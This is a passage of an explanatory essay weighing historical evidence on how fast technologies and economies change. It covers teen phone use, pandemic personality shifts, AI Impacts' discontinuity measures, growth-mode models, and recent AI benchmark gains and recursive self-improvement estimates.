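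Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* and argued that the evidence doesn't support his causal claim. Many studies find no link or a weak one, and unhappiness may lead teenagers to use their phones more. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge and Haidt replied that this figure combines boys with girls and television with social media, and that the link is considerably stronger for girls who use social media heavily.

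Experiments can separate cause from correlation, and most of the effects found this way are small. In 2025 Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported on about 35,000 Americans whom they had paid to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of emotional well-being by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram by 0.04. In another experiment published that year, Noah Castelo and colleagues blocked mobile internet on 467 volunteers' phones for two weeks and found much larger gains in mood and attention. However, these volunteers wanted to cut down their use, and most did not keep the block on for the full two weeks.

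Evidence on younger people has been less favourable to Haidt. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools in 2025 and found no better mental well-being at schools that restricted phones. In a study published in early 2026, University of Manchester researchers followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years and found that heavier social media use did not predict more anxiety or depression a year later.

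Haidt reasonably objects that a girl who gives up Instagram for an experiment still has friends who use it, so her experience is weak evidence of what would happen if they all stopped. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which began in December 2025, may eventually provide a better test. Meanwhile, the share of American teenagers with a recent depressive episode fell to about 15 percent in 2024, roughly its level before the pandemic, even though teenagers had not given up their phones.

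If phones caused the entire rise in teenage depression between 2010 and 2021, they added about 12 cases for every 100 teenagers. That would be a public-health disaster, but most teenagers would still not be depressed, and depression existed long before phones.

### Personality during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted nearly everybody's life within a few weeks, so it is a good test of whether a sudden shared event can change people. *Differential personality change earlier and later in the coronavirus pandemic* (Sutin, Stephan and colleagues, 2022) uses questionnaires from 7,109 American adults who had described their personalities at least once before March 2020 and once afterwards. The questions covered five broad traits: neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad), extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

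In 2020, neuroticism was slightly lower than before the pandemic, and the other traits had not changed. *Change in five-factor model personality traits during the acute phase* (Sutin, Luchetti and colleagues, 2020) had already reported the same surprising dip among 2,137 people in the pandemic's first weeks. By 2021–22, neuroticism had returned to its pre-pandemic level, but the other four traits had declined by about a tenth of a standard deviation, about as much as adults ordinarily change in ten years. The declines in agreeableness and conscientiousness were largest among people under 30, whose conscientiousness fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation. People over 65 showed no significant decline in any of the four.

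Sutin and colleagues could not attribute the changes to the pandemic alone, since the same two years included large protests and the attack on the US Capitol. Different people answered in 2020 and in 2021–22, and the questionnaires measured how people see themselves. In 2022 it was also too early to tell whether the declines would last. The small size of the changes is evidence for premise 2. Earlier studies of an earthquake in New Zealand and a hurricane in the United States had found little or no change in average personality, and the averages changed only slightly during a pandemic that disrupted daily life worldwide for two years.

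### Chatbots and thinking

Chatbots have reached about half of American adults in less than four years, and some people fear that they weaken thinking. The best-known study is a 2025 preprint from the MIT Media Lab, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, in which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without help. Electrodes on the scalp recorded weaker connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group, and most of that group could not correctly quote from an essay they had just finished. But one would expect less brain activity during an easier task, and it doesn't mean that the brain has changed. Only 18 people returned for the final session, in which they switched methods.

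In a larger experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17 percent worse on an exam taken without it. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores even more and did almost no harm to exam scores.

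Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar pattern among programmers in a study published by Anthropic in January 2026. They asked 52 people to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a later quiz, and those without one scored 67 percent. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than people who only had it write the code. The result runs against Anthropic's commercial interest. By contrast, a 2025 trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues found that 194 Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class.

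These experiments measure how well people learn particular material over hours or weeks. Students who copied answers knew less mathematics, but this does not show that they had become less able to learn it. A 2025 survey of 319 office workers by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon researchers found that those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically when using it. These self-reports cannot establish whether they also think less critically when not using AI.

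### Shifted averages and new kinds of mind

One way to judge the depth of a change is to pick one person affected by it and one person not affected, and ask how likely the first is to score higher. With no effect, the chance is 50 percent. These figures assume that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width:

| Change | Effect in standard deviations | Chance that the affected person scores higher |
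|---|---|---|
| Iodised salt, most deficient quarter | +1.0 | 76% |
| Flynn effect over thirty years | +0.56 | 65% |
| Leaded petrol, born 1966–70 | −0.39 | 39% |
| Pandemic, four personality traits | −0.1 | 47% |
| Six weeks without Instagram, well-being | +0.04 | 51% |

Even with iodine, a person who went without it outscores a person who received it about a quarter of the time. If the difference were four standard deviations, the person with the advantage would score higher more than 99 percent of the time, and it would be natural to speak of a new kind of mind. None of the changes in the table is close to that size. Literacy is different, because readers and non-readers barely overlap in what they can do with a page of text. But almost any healthy person can learn to read, and doing so seems to leave most other abilities much as they were.

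Several of these changes happened quickly. Salt makers began adding iodine within about a year, the pandemic arrived in weeks, and smartphones reached nearly all American teenagers within a decade. A short period is therefore not the obstacle here that it was for genetic change.

Iodine and lead act in early childhood, so, like other such causes, they did not reach most of the national population within one generation. The pandemic reached nearly everyone but changed them little. Uzbekistan's literacy campaign probably did best on this test, because it taught adults as well as children.

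Most of the larger changes lasted for the people who underwent them. A child spared iodine deficiency benefits for life, and people who learn to read rarely forget how. In a population, the changes last only as long as people keep iodising salt and teaching children to read. Norway's falling scores show that a rise in the average can reverse, even between brothers in the same family.

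## Sudden jumps in what technology can do

A technology can appear suddenly and still spread slowly. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a short message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The first telegraph cable under the Atlantic cut this to a few hours, but it failed after about a month, and no other cable worked until 1866. When service resumed, a short telegram cost £20, which took a labourer months to earn, so most customers were governments, newspapers and merchants, while most people still wrote letters.

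To see how abruptly a capability can appear, one needs records of the best that anyone could do at each date, rather than adoption curves.

### Measuring a jump in years

Researchers led by Katja Grace at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, investigated how often technologies had leapt ahead of their own trends. Their *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated until 2020) measures each leap, or discontinuity, by the number of years of earlier progress it equals.

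To calculate it, they fit a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier records. They then divide the new advance by the yearly rate of progress and subtract the years since the last record:

discontinuity = (new record − old record) / yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and then jumps by 200, which is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the jump happens all at once, it is a 100-year discontinuity. If five years have passed since the last record, those years are subtracted, leaving a 95-year discontinuity. Under AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a century without progress followed by 100 years' worth in one step therefore does not count as a discontinuity.

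The researchers examined 38 measures in about 21 areas of technology. They found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, and 39 of these were of a hundred years or more. Many came from sparse or erratic records, in which an odd value is not very surprising, so a researcher also judged whether each one clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events produced a clear break of a century or more:

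| Event | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ship | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
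| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Blast per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium-based superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Such a break occurred in 12 of the 38 measures, or 32 percent. The researchers treat this share as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because they were looking for jumps. They started with about ninety suggestions of abrupt change, many of them sent in response to a publicly offered reward, and investigated those they could find data for. An earlier AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, described large jumps as rare. After the full count, Grace wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that they were more common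 than she had thought, though still not that common.

The size of a jump depends heavily on what is measured and which past trend it is compared with. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of naval ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. It was a commercial failure, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

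Some jumps happen because steady progress crosses a threshold. When the Wright brothers first flew in 1903, their aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner but could travel only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the next 16 years, but they could not break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone who followed aviation could have foreseen this jump, which would have looked sudden from the record of Atlantic crossings alone.

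Jumps were also more frequent on narrow measures. Measures of particular products' features, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Penicillin did not produce even a ten-year discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling.

### Nuclear weapons

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the rating of the best explosives rose from roughly 0.5 to 2. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945 weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, which gives a rating of about 4,500.

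The rating's rise from 0.5 to 2 took two doublings, at about 500 years each. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes another 11, which would have needed about 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact figures and gets about 7,000 years, or over 3,000 with other plausible trends. The rating had reached 5 million by 1960, according to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015).

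The jump was so large because chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, whereas nuclear weapons release the far greater energy inside the nucleus. Chemists could not have reached 4,500 by improving TNT, and there was no series of intermediate explosives to work through.

The bomb also came very soon after the discovery behind it. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium atoms could split. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. The United States tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima with another on 6 August, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment. The project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, which a peacetime government might well have refused to spend.

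Early nuclear bombs brought no comparable gain in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts estimates that each additional bomb cost about $16,800 per tonne of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,400 per tonne. Both figures are rough, and the TNT figure excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they have already searched hard for small improvements.

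The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Outside the two cities, the bombs did little to change daily life, including people's homes, work and health. Japan surrendered nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima, which let millions of soldiers go home, though historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender.

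Over the following decades, nuclear weapons affected everyone indirectly. Governments acquired the power to destroy each other's cities within hours, and the United States spent more than $5 trillion on its arsenal in about fifty years. Fallout from tests left traces of radioactive material in people's bodies worldwide and probably caused some cancers, but human bodies and minds still worked as they had before. By the four tests, the bomb was not a turning point, because it fails the test of depth. Nuclear power spread at an ordinary pace. A reactor first supplied a public grid in 1954, in the Soviet Union, and some seventy years later nuclear plants generate about 9 percent of the world's electricity.

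### Growth modes

A single technology can improve suddenly without adding much to the world's total output, so whether whole economies have ever jumped is a separate question. The economist Robin Hanson thinks they have, though only a few times. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He describes history as a few long periods, or modes, and says output doubled at fairly regular intervals within each one.

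In his simpler model, total output is the sum of several quantities, each growing exponentially, so a fast-growing activity can exist for a long time before anyone notices its effect on the total. Suppose industry starts at a thousandth of the size of farming and doubles every 15 years, while farming doubles every 860 years. Industry takes about 150 years to catch up, and most of the visible change comes in the last few decades, even though both growth rates stay constant.

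The model that Hanson prefers combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When *a* is 1, this is the simple sum. With a larger *a*, the new mode tends to replace the old one, and the transition is abrupt. With *a* near zero, the two modes support each other, and the transition is slow. Hanson's best-fit value of *a* is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two modes that competed for the same land, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

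| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed transition | 58 years | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the preferred model, the world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new mode increased growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson estimated when such a mode would begin in several ways, and most gave dates between the 2060s and 2120. But one, based on how much output had grown during the hunting and farming modes, gave 1976 or 1996, and no new mode began then.

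Two transitions between economic modes are very few to generalise from. Hanson also counts the earlier growth of animal brains as a mode, but brain growth is not an economy. The 6.3-year doubling time is doubtful too. He explains that the industrial mode has not fully taken over yet, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, which is slower than in either version of his model. In the abstract of his later version, Hanson is more cautious and writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode.

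### Smooth acceleration

Other economists think growth has sped up along a single curve. Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that larger populations have more ideas, and that everyone can use the same idea at once. Better techniques then feed more people, who have more ideas. He found that the world population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size for most of the last million years. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another after the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions, which had started with more people, had denser populations and better technology, as his theory predicts.

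David Roodman, in a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, modelled world output since 10,000 BC with a similar formula:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here *y* is output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant, but if *B* is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55, which makes each doubling about 32 percent shorter. If the next one takes 20 years, the following ones take 13.7 years, 9.3 years and so on. This infinite series of doublings adds up to about 63 years, after which output would be infinite. This is a mathematical singularity, and since infinite output is impossible, the formula must fail before then.

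Roodman added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, and ran the model thousands of times. The median run from 2019 reached infinity in 2047. He does not take the date literally. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues made a similar calculation for population, apparently as a joke, and predicted infinitely many people on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

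Growth in economic output has also slowed. *Hyperbolic growth* estimates that output took about 1,000 years to double after the start of the first century, then 600 years to double again. By its estimates, the doubling that ended in 1975 took only 15 years, but the next took 20. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* concludes that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-term pattern.

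Roodman's own checks also count against a perfectly smooth curve. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and ran it forward to 1820, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the runs. In similar checks, output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, while output since 1990 was low compared with the model's predictions. The nineteenth century therefore looks more like a break with the past than the model implies.

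### What early data can settle

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who studies the effects of AI, argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the early figures are too unreliable to show a long acceleration in growth. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but thinks a single transition explains the data at least as well as an acceleration over thousands of years.

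Estimates of early population growth depend heavily on uncertain figures. For example, if the world had 200 million people in AD 1 and 300 million in 1000, population grew by about 0.04 percent a year. If it had 100 million in AD 1, population grew almost three times as fast, and if it had 300 million, population did not grow at all. Depending on which figure is right, growth before the year 1000 could have been speeding up or slowing down.

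The rival models also share much of their evidence. Hanson, Kremer and Roodman all rely on estimates that draw on an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." The economist Angus Maddison's series is only partly independent, because it relies heavily on the same atlas for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Estimates of output before 1800 are mostly population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income.

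Roodman replied in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that Garfinkel had mainly argued against a growth rate exactly proportional to output, where *B* is 1. Any *B* above zero still leads to infinity, only more slowly. Roodman agreed that accelerations may come in episodes, and that these may all be over. But he pointed out that episodes would not rule out a singularity, since on Hanson's pattern the next episode would be faster than any before. The shape of the curve therefore matters less than whether another acceleration is coming, which the ancient data cannot settle.

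### Britain's industrial revolution

Records for the industrial revolution are much better, and they make it look slower than historians once thought. In the 1960s, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British income per person rose by about 1.6 percent a year between 1801 and 1831. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered this to about 0.5 percent, in work they restated together in 1992. Over those thirty years, the average person would have become about 60 percent richer at the older rate, but only about 16 percent richer at the revised rate.

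Much of the difference came from cotton, because mechanised cotton mills expanded extremely fast and older indexes of industrial output gave them too much weight. Suppose cotton grows by 7 percent a year and everything else by 1 percent. If cotton is 15 percent of the economy, total growth is 1.9 percent, but if it is 5 percent, total growth is 1.3 percent. Most British workers in 1800 were in farming, building, domestic service and crafts that machines had hardly changed.

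Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected, also in 1992, that national averages hide how radical the change was. A spinner in Lancashire lived through a revolution, even if average income barely moved. Their point is fair, but it supports a sudden change in one industry and region, not in the whole country. The nineteenth century still broke with earlier history, because growth of even 0.5 percent a year, sustained for generations, was unusual, though the break took longer than one generation.

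### A jump on one AI benchmark

A similar contrast has appeared in AI this year. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI model scored 0.50 percent when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September.

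These scores are comparable because they come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI, so the gap between 62.7 and 99.9 is not progress over time.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, to 167 for Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

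Averaging explains part of the contrast. If an index were the plain average of twenty benchmarks, and one of them rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent while the others did not change, the index would rise by only about 3 points. The choice of benchmarks also contributes, because people design new ones around tasks that current models fail. A new test therefore starts near zero and has the most room to rise, while older tests in the index may be close to 100 percent.

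Steady improvement can also produce a sudden jump in what a technology can do when it crosses a threshold, as it did with transatlantic flight. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 steps and any mistake makes the solution wrong. A model that gets each step right 77 percent of the time solves about 0.5 percent of such puzzles (0.77²⁰). At 98 percent per step, it solves about 67 percent.

Epoch's index estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and assumes that scores follow an S-curve as ability rises. The natural measure of progress on such a curve is the log-odds of the score, which rises steadily when ability does. The frequency of a gene variant under steady selection also follows a straight line on this scale. The log-odds on ARC-AGI-3 were about −5.3 in March, −0.8 in late July and 0.5 in early September, so they rose by roughly one unit a month in both intervals.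 Three scores from different models are too few to establish a trend, but they are consistent with steady improvement in ability.

Astra's gain would not count as a large discontinuity under AI Impacts' method either. Between March and July, the best score rose by about 7.4 points a month. At that rate, Astra's further gain of 32.5 points would have taken 4.4 months. It took about six weeks, so the model was about three months early. The method measures jumps in years of earlier progress, so a field that is already moving very fast can change enormously without a large discontinuity.

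## Whether the record makes a sudden singularity implausible

The best AI score on the ARC-AGI-3 test rose from near zero to over 60 percent in six months, while most offices and hospitals changed far less. The argument from history holds only if this gap lasts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known recent case that it will.

### AI as normal technology

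Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" despite their enormous effects. They divide a technology's progress into four stages, each with its own speed limits. In slides of the same title, Narayanan illustrates the stages with software. Researchers develop a language model, a company builds a code editor around it, some people use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually society adapts to software tailored to each person. The later stages depend on how quickly people learn and organisations and laws change, so he expects the effects to unfold over decades.

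In September 2025 the pair published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. They also distinguish between offering a capability and getting people to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on any given day.

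The outside world may also slow development itself. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra summarizes Narayanan's argument that a self-driving car or a travel-booking program has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from those failures. Its developers must wait for the failures to happen, and people may not want to be test subjects.

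AI researchers also seem to expect a long gap between invention and use. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap may come from the wording, since rephrasing a question about the same event could move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

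Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. This is consistent, because their thesis is about adoption, not benchmark scores. But it also means that most of their evidence is slow adoption in the past, so their argument largely depends on how well that evidence applies to AI.

### More code but few more releases

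AI should have its fastest effects in software, because programmers adopted it early and can distribute their work over the internet. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of the AI tools those developers used. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes to the code, by 40 percent. The cumulative gain was 140 percent with interactive coding agents and 180 percent with agents that work on their own.

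The gain shrank at each later step. According to MIT Sloan, developers with these tools started 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases. Quartz (2026) puts the rise in releases at 20 percent, so the exact figure is uncertain. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total app use did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues blame the steps that people still do. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25, which is very low. A standard formula with that elasticity shows what it implies:

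output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here c is the amount of coding and h is the human work around it, such as reviewing code and deciding what to build. Both start at 1 and are assumed, for simplicity, to have equal weight. If coding rises by 180 percent, c is 2.8 and output rises by 24 percent. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26 percent, because h stays at 1.

This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and it comes from an industry with few of the legal and physical obstacles found in medicine or transport. But the gain in output stays small only if h stays at 1, meaning that people keep doing the reviewing and planning at their current speed. If AI also sped up that work 2.8 times, output would rise by the full 180 percent.

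### Two ways around slow adoption

The most common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may speed up its own adoption. Factories took decades to rebuild around electric motors, partly because architects and managers had to learn how to design the new buildings. A motor could not help them do that, but a sufficiently capable AI could draw up plans, train staff and write software to connect old machines to new ones.

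In one small example, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that automatically sends difficult questions to a thinking model, and AI as Normal Technology reports that use of these models rose dramatically. Users who had ignored thinking models for a year got their benefits without learning anything. This was easy because nobody else had to agree to the change. AI can draft a new law on medical liability, but a legislature still has to pass it, and patients still have to trust the hospital. The reply is therefore stronger where adoption is slow because people lack knowledge than where it is slow because they must consent.

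The other reply is that the most important change may not need public adoption. In Good's intelligence explosion, now usually called recursive self-improvement, machines design better machines, which could happen inside a few laboratories. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand people to hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI systems working on AI. The blogger Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this process leads to superhuman AI within a few years. He regards recursive self-improvement as the main point of disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

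They disagree even about that, because in their view the outside obstacles to building and using powerful AI would remain however much an AI improved its own design. But they concede in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework is correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He added that he was not losing sleep over that possibility.

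That exception covers the event Good predicted. The thesis can explain why the effects of an intelligence explosion might spread slowly, but it can't show that no explosion will happen. Evidence on whether one will happen has to come from AI research.

### Feedback inside the laboratories

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It has a threshold of 1, like the factor *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, and in their simplest calibration the condition is:

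return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

"Efficiency" means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the computing power. The team set the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimated from Epoch AI's data that a 2.7-fold gain in effective computing power adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term therefore must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

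One estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from AI. This year, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded. To average 15 percent, the gain would have had to be more than ninefold.

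The true figure may be lower than 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain, and engineering is only part of research. But an average can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had added 3 percent each and the last eight had added 15 percent each, the total gain would still be slightly under fourfold, but the loop would now be at the threshold.

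The threshold is uncertain too. The paper cites one estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. With research inputs still tripling, that would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the estimated gain. But research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is a reasonable best guess, but modest changes in the assumptions would reverse it.

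AI companies' own figures show AI quickly taking over research work. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led", under human supervision, 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and the company did not report a sustained doubling of its overall pace. Claude also writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from under 5 percent before its coding tool appeared, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces.

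Most of these figures measure how much AI the companies use or how much code it writes, and the GitHub results suggest that increases in either do not necessarily mean progress. If the loop were already strong, AI's abilities should be improving faster than before, but the best scores on Epoch's index have stayed close to their earlier trend. The sharpest increases in AI use are only months old, though, so their effects may not have appeared yet.

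AI also made only small contributions in an outside test, The Decoder reports. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model in the shortest time, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the record. The test was hard because people had already found the easiest improvements.

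The loop could also start and then stop. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing that process needs, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and much more slowly at other work the economy needs. Chips could also run short, and local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

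This research gives sceptics a better historical argument than slow adoption does. In industries from farming to semiconductors, new ideas have become harder to find, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. If AI research follows the same pattern, each improvement will make the next one harder, and Good's intelligence explosion may never start. In these models, the explosion follows only if the extra research outweighs the growing difficulty, whereas Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

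Nobody knows yet which effect will be stronger. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of the paper's authors wrote that the evidence for the various bottlenecks was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. In an international report on AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. Their writing group included both Kapoor and Tom Davidson, who studies how an intelligence explosion could happen.

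### Laplace's rule

Sceptics can also argue from history without any theory of AI. No singularity has ever occurred, so one may seem very unlikely to occur soon. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace provided a formula for such cases. If nothing is known in advance about an event's probability, and the event has happened *s* times in *n* similar trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

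(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no successes, this is 1/(n + 2). Our species is about 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries, which gives a chance of 1/3,002, or about 0.03 percent, for the next century. If the trials are instead the 25 major technologies in Comin and Mestieri's study, the chance is 1/27, or 3.7 percent, for the next major technology. Other choices of reference class, the set of past cases used for the estimate, give very different answers:

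| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Chance at the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| A century of our species | 3,000, no successes | 0.03% |
| A year since the ENIAC computer's unveiling in 1946 | 80, no successes | 1.2% |
| A major technology | 25, no successes | 3.7% |
| An economic growth mode giving way to a much faster one | 2, both successes | 75% |
| A machine that can design better machines than people can | None | 50% |

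The chances are hard to compare directly because they refer to different periods. After *n* failures, the rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one of the next *m* trials succeeds. Thirty more years of computing would have a 27 percent chance of producing a singularity, about 800 times the first row's figure for a century.

The rule assumes that the trials are alike, but these differ in important ways. For nearly all of the 3,000 centuries, nobody could have built a thinking machine, so those centuries are no more evidence about AI than the years before aeroplanes are evidence about whether an aeroplane could cross the Atlantic. The 25 technologies are more relevant, but a steamship or a telephone cannot design its successor. The last row is for the most relevant cases, and there are none, so its 50 percent is only the rule's starting assumption and is not based on any observations.

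Another problem with that starting assumption is that it gives every kind of event an even chance at the first trial, including events we have no reason to expect. The rule would have put the chance of a singularity in the first century of human existence at 50 percent. Its estimate can therefore be too high for a far-fetched event, and it can also be too low if conditions have changed to make the event more likely.

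The count of successes is also open to dispute. Iodised salt narrowly failed the tests for a turning point, and counting it as a success would raise the sceptic's figure from 3.7 percent (1/27) to 7.4 percent (2/27).

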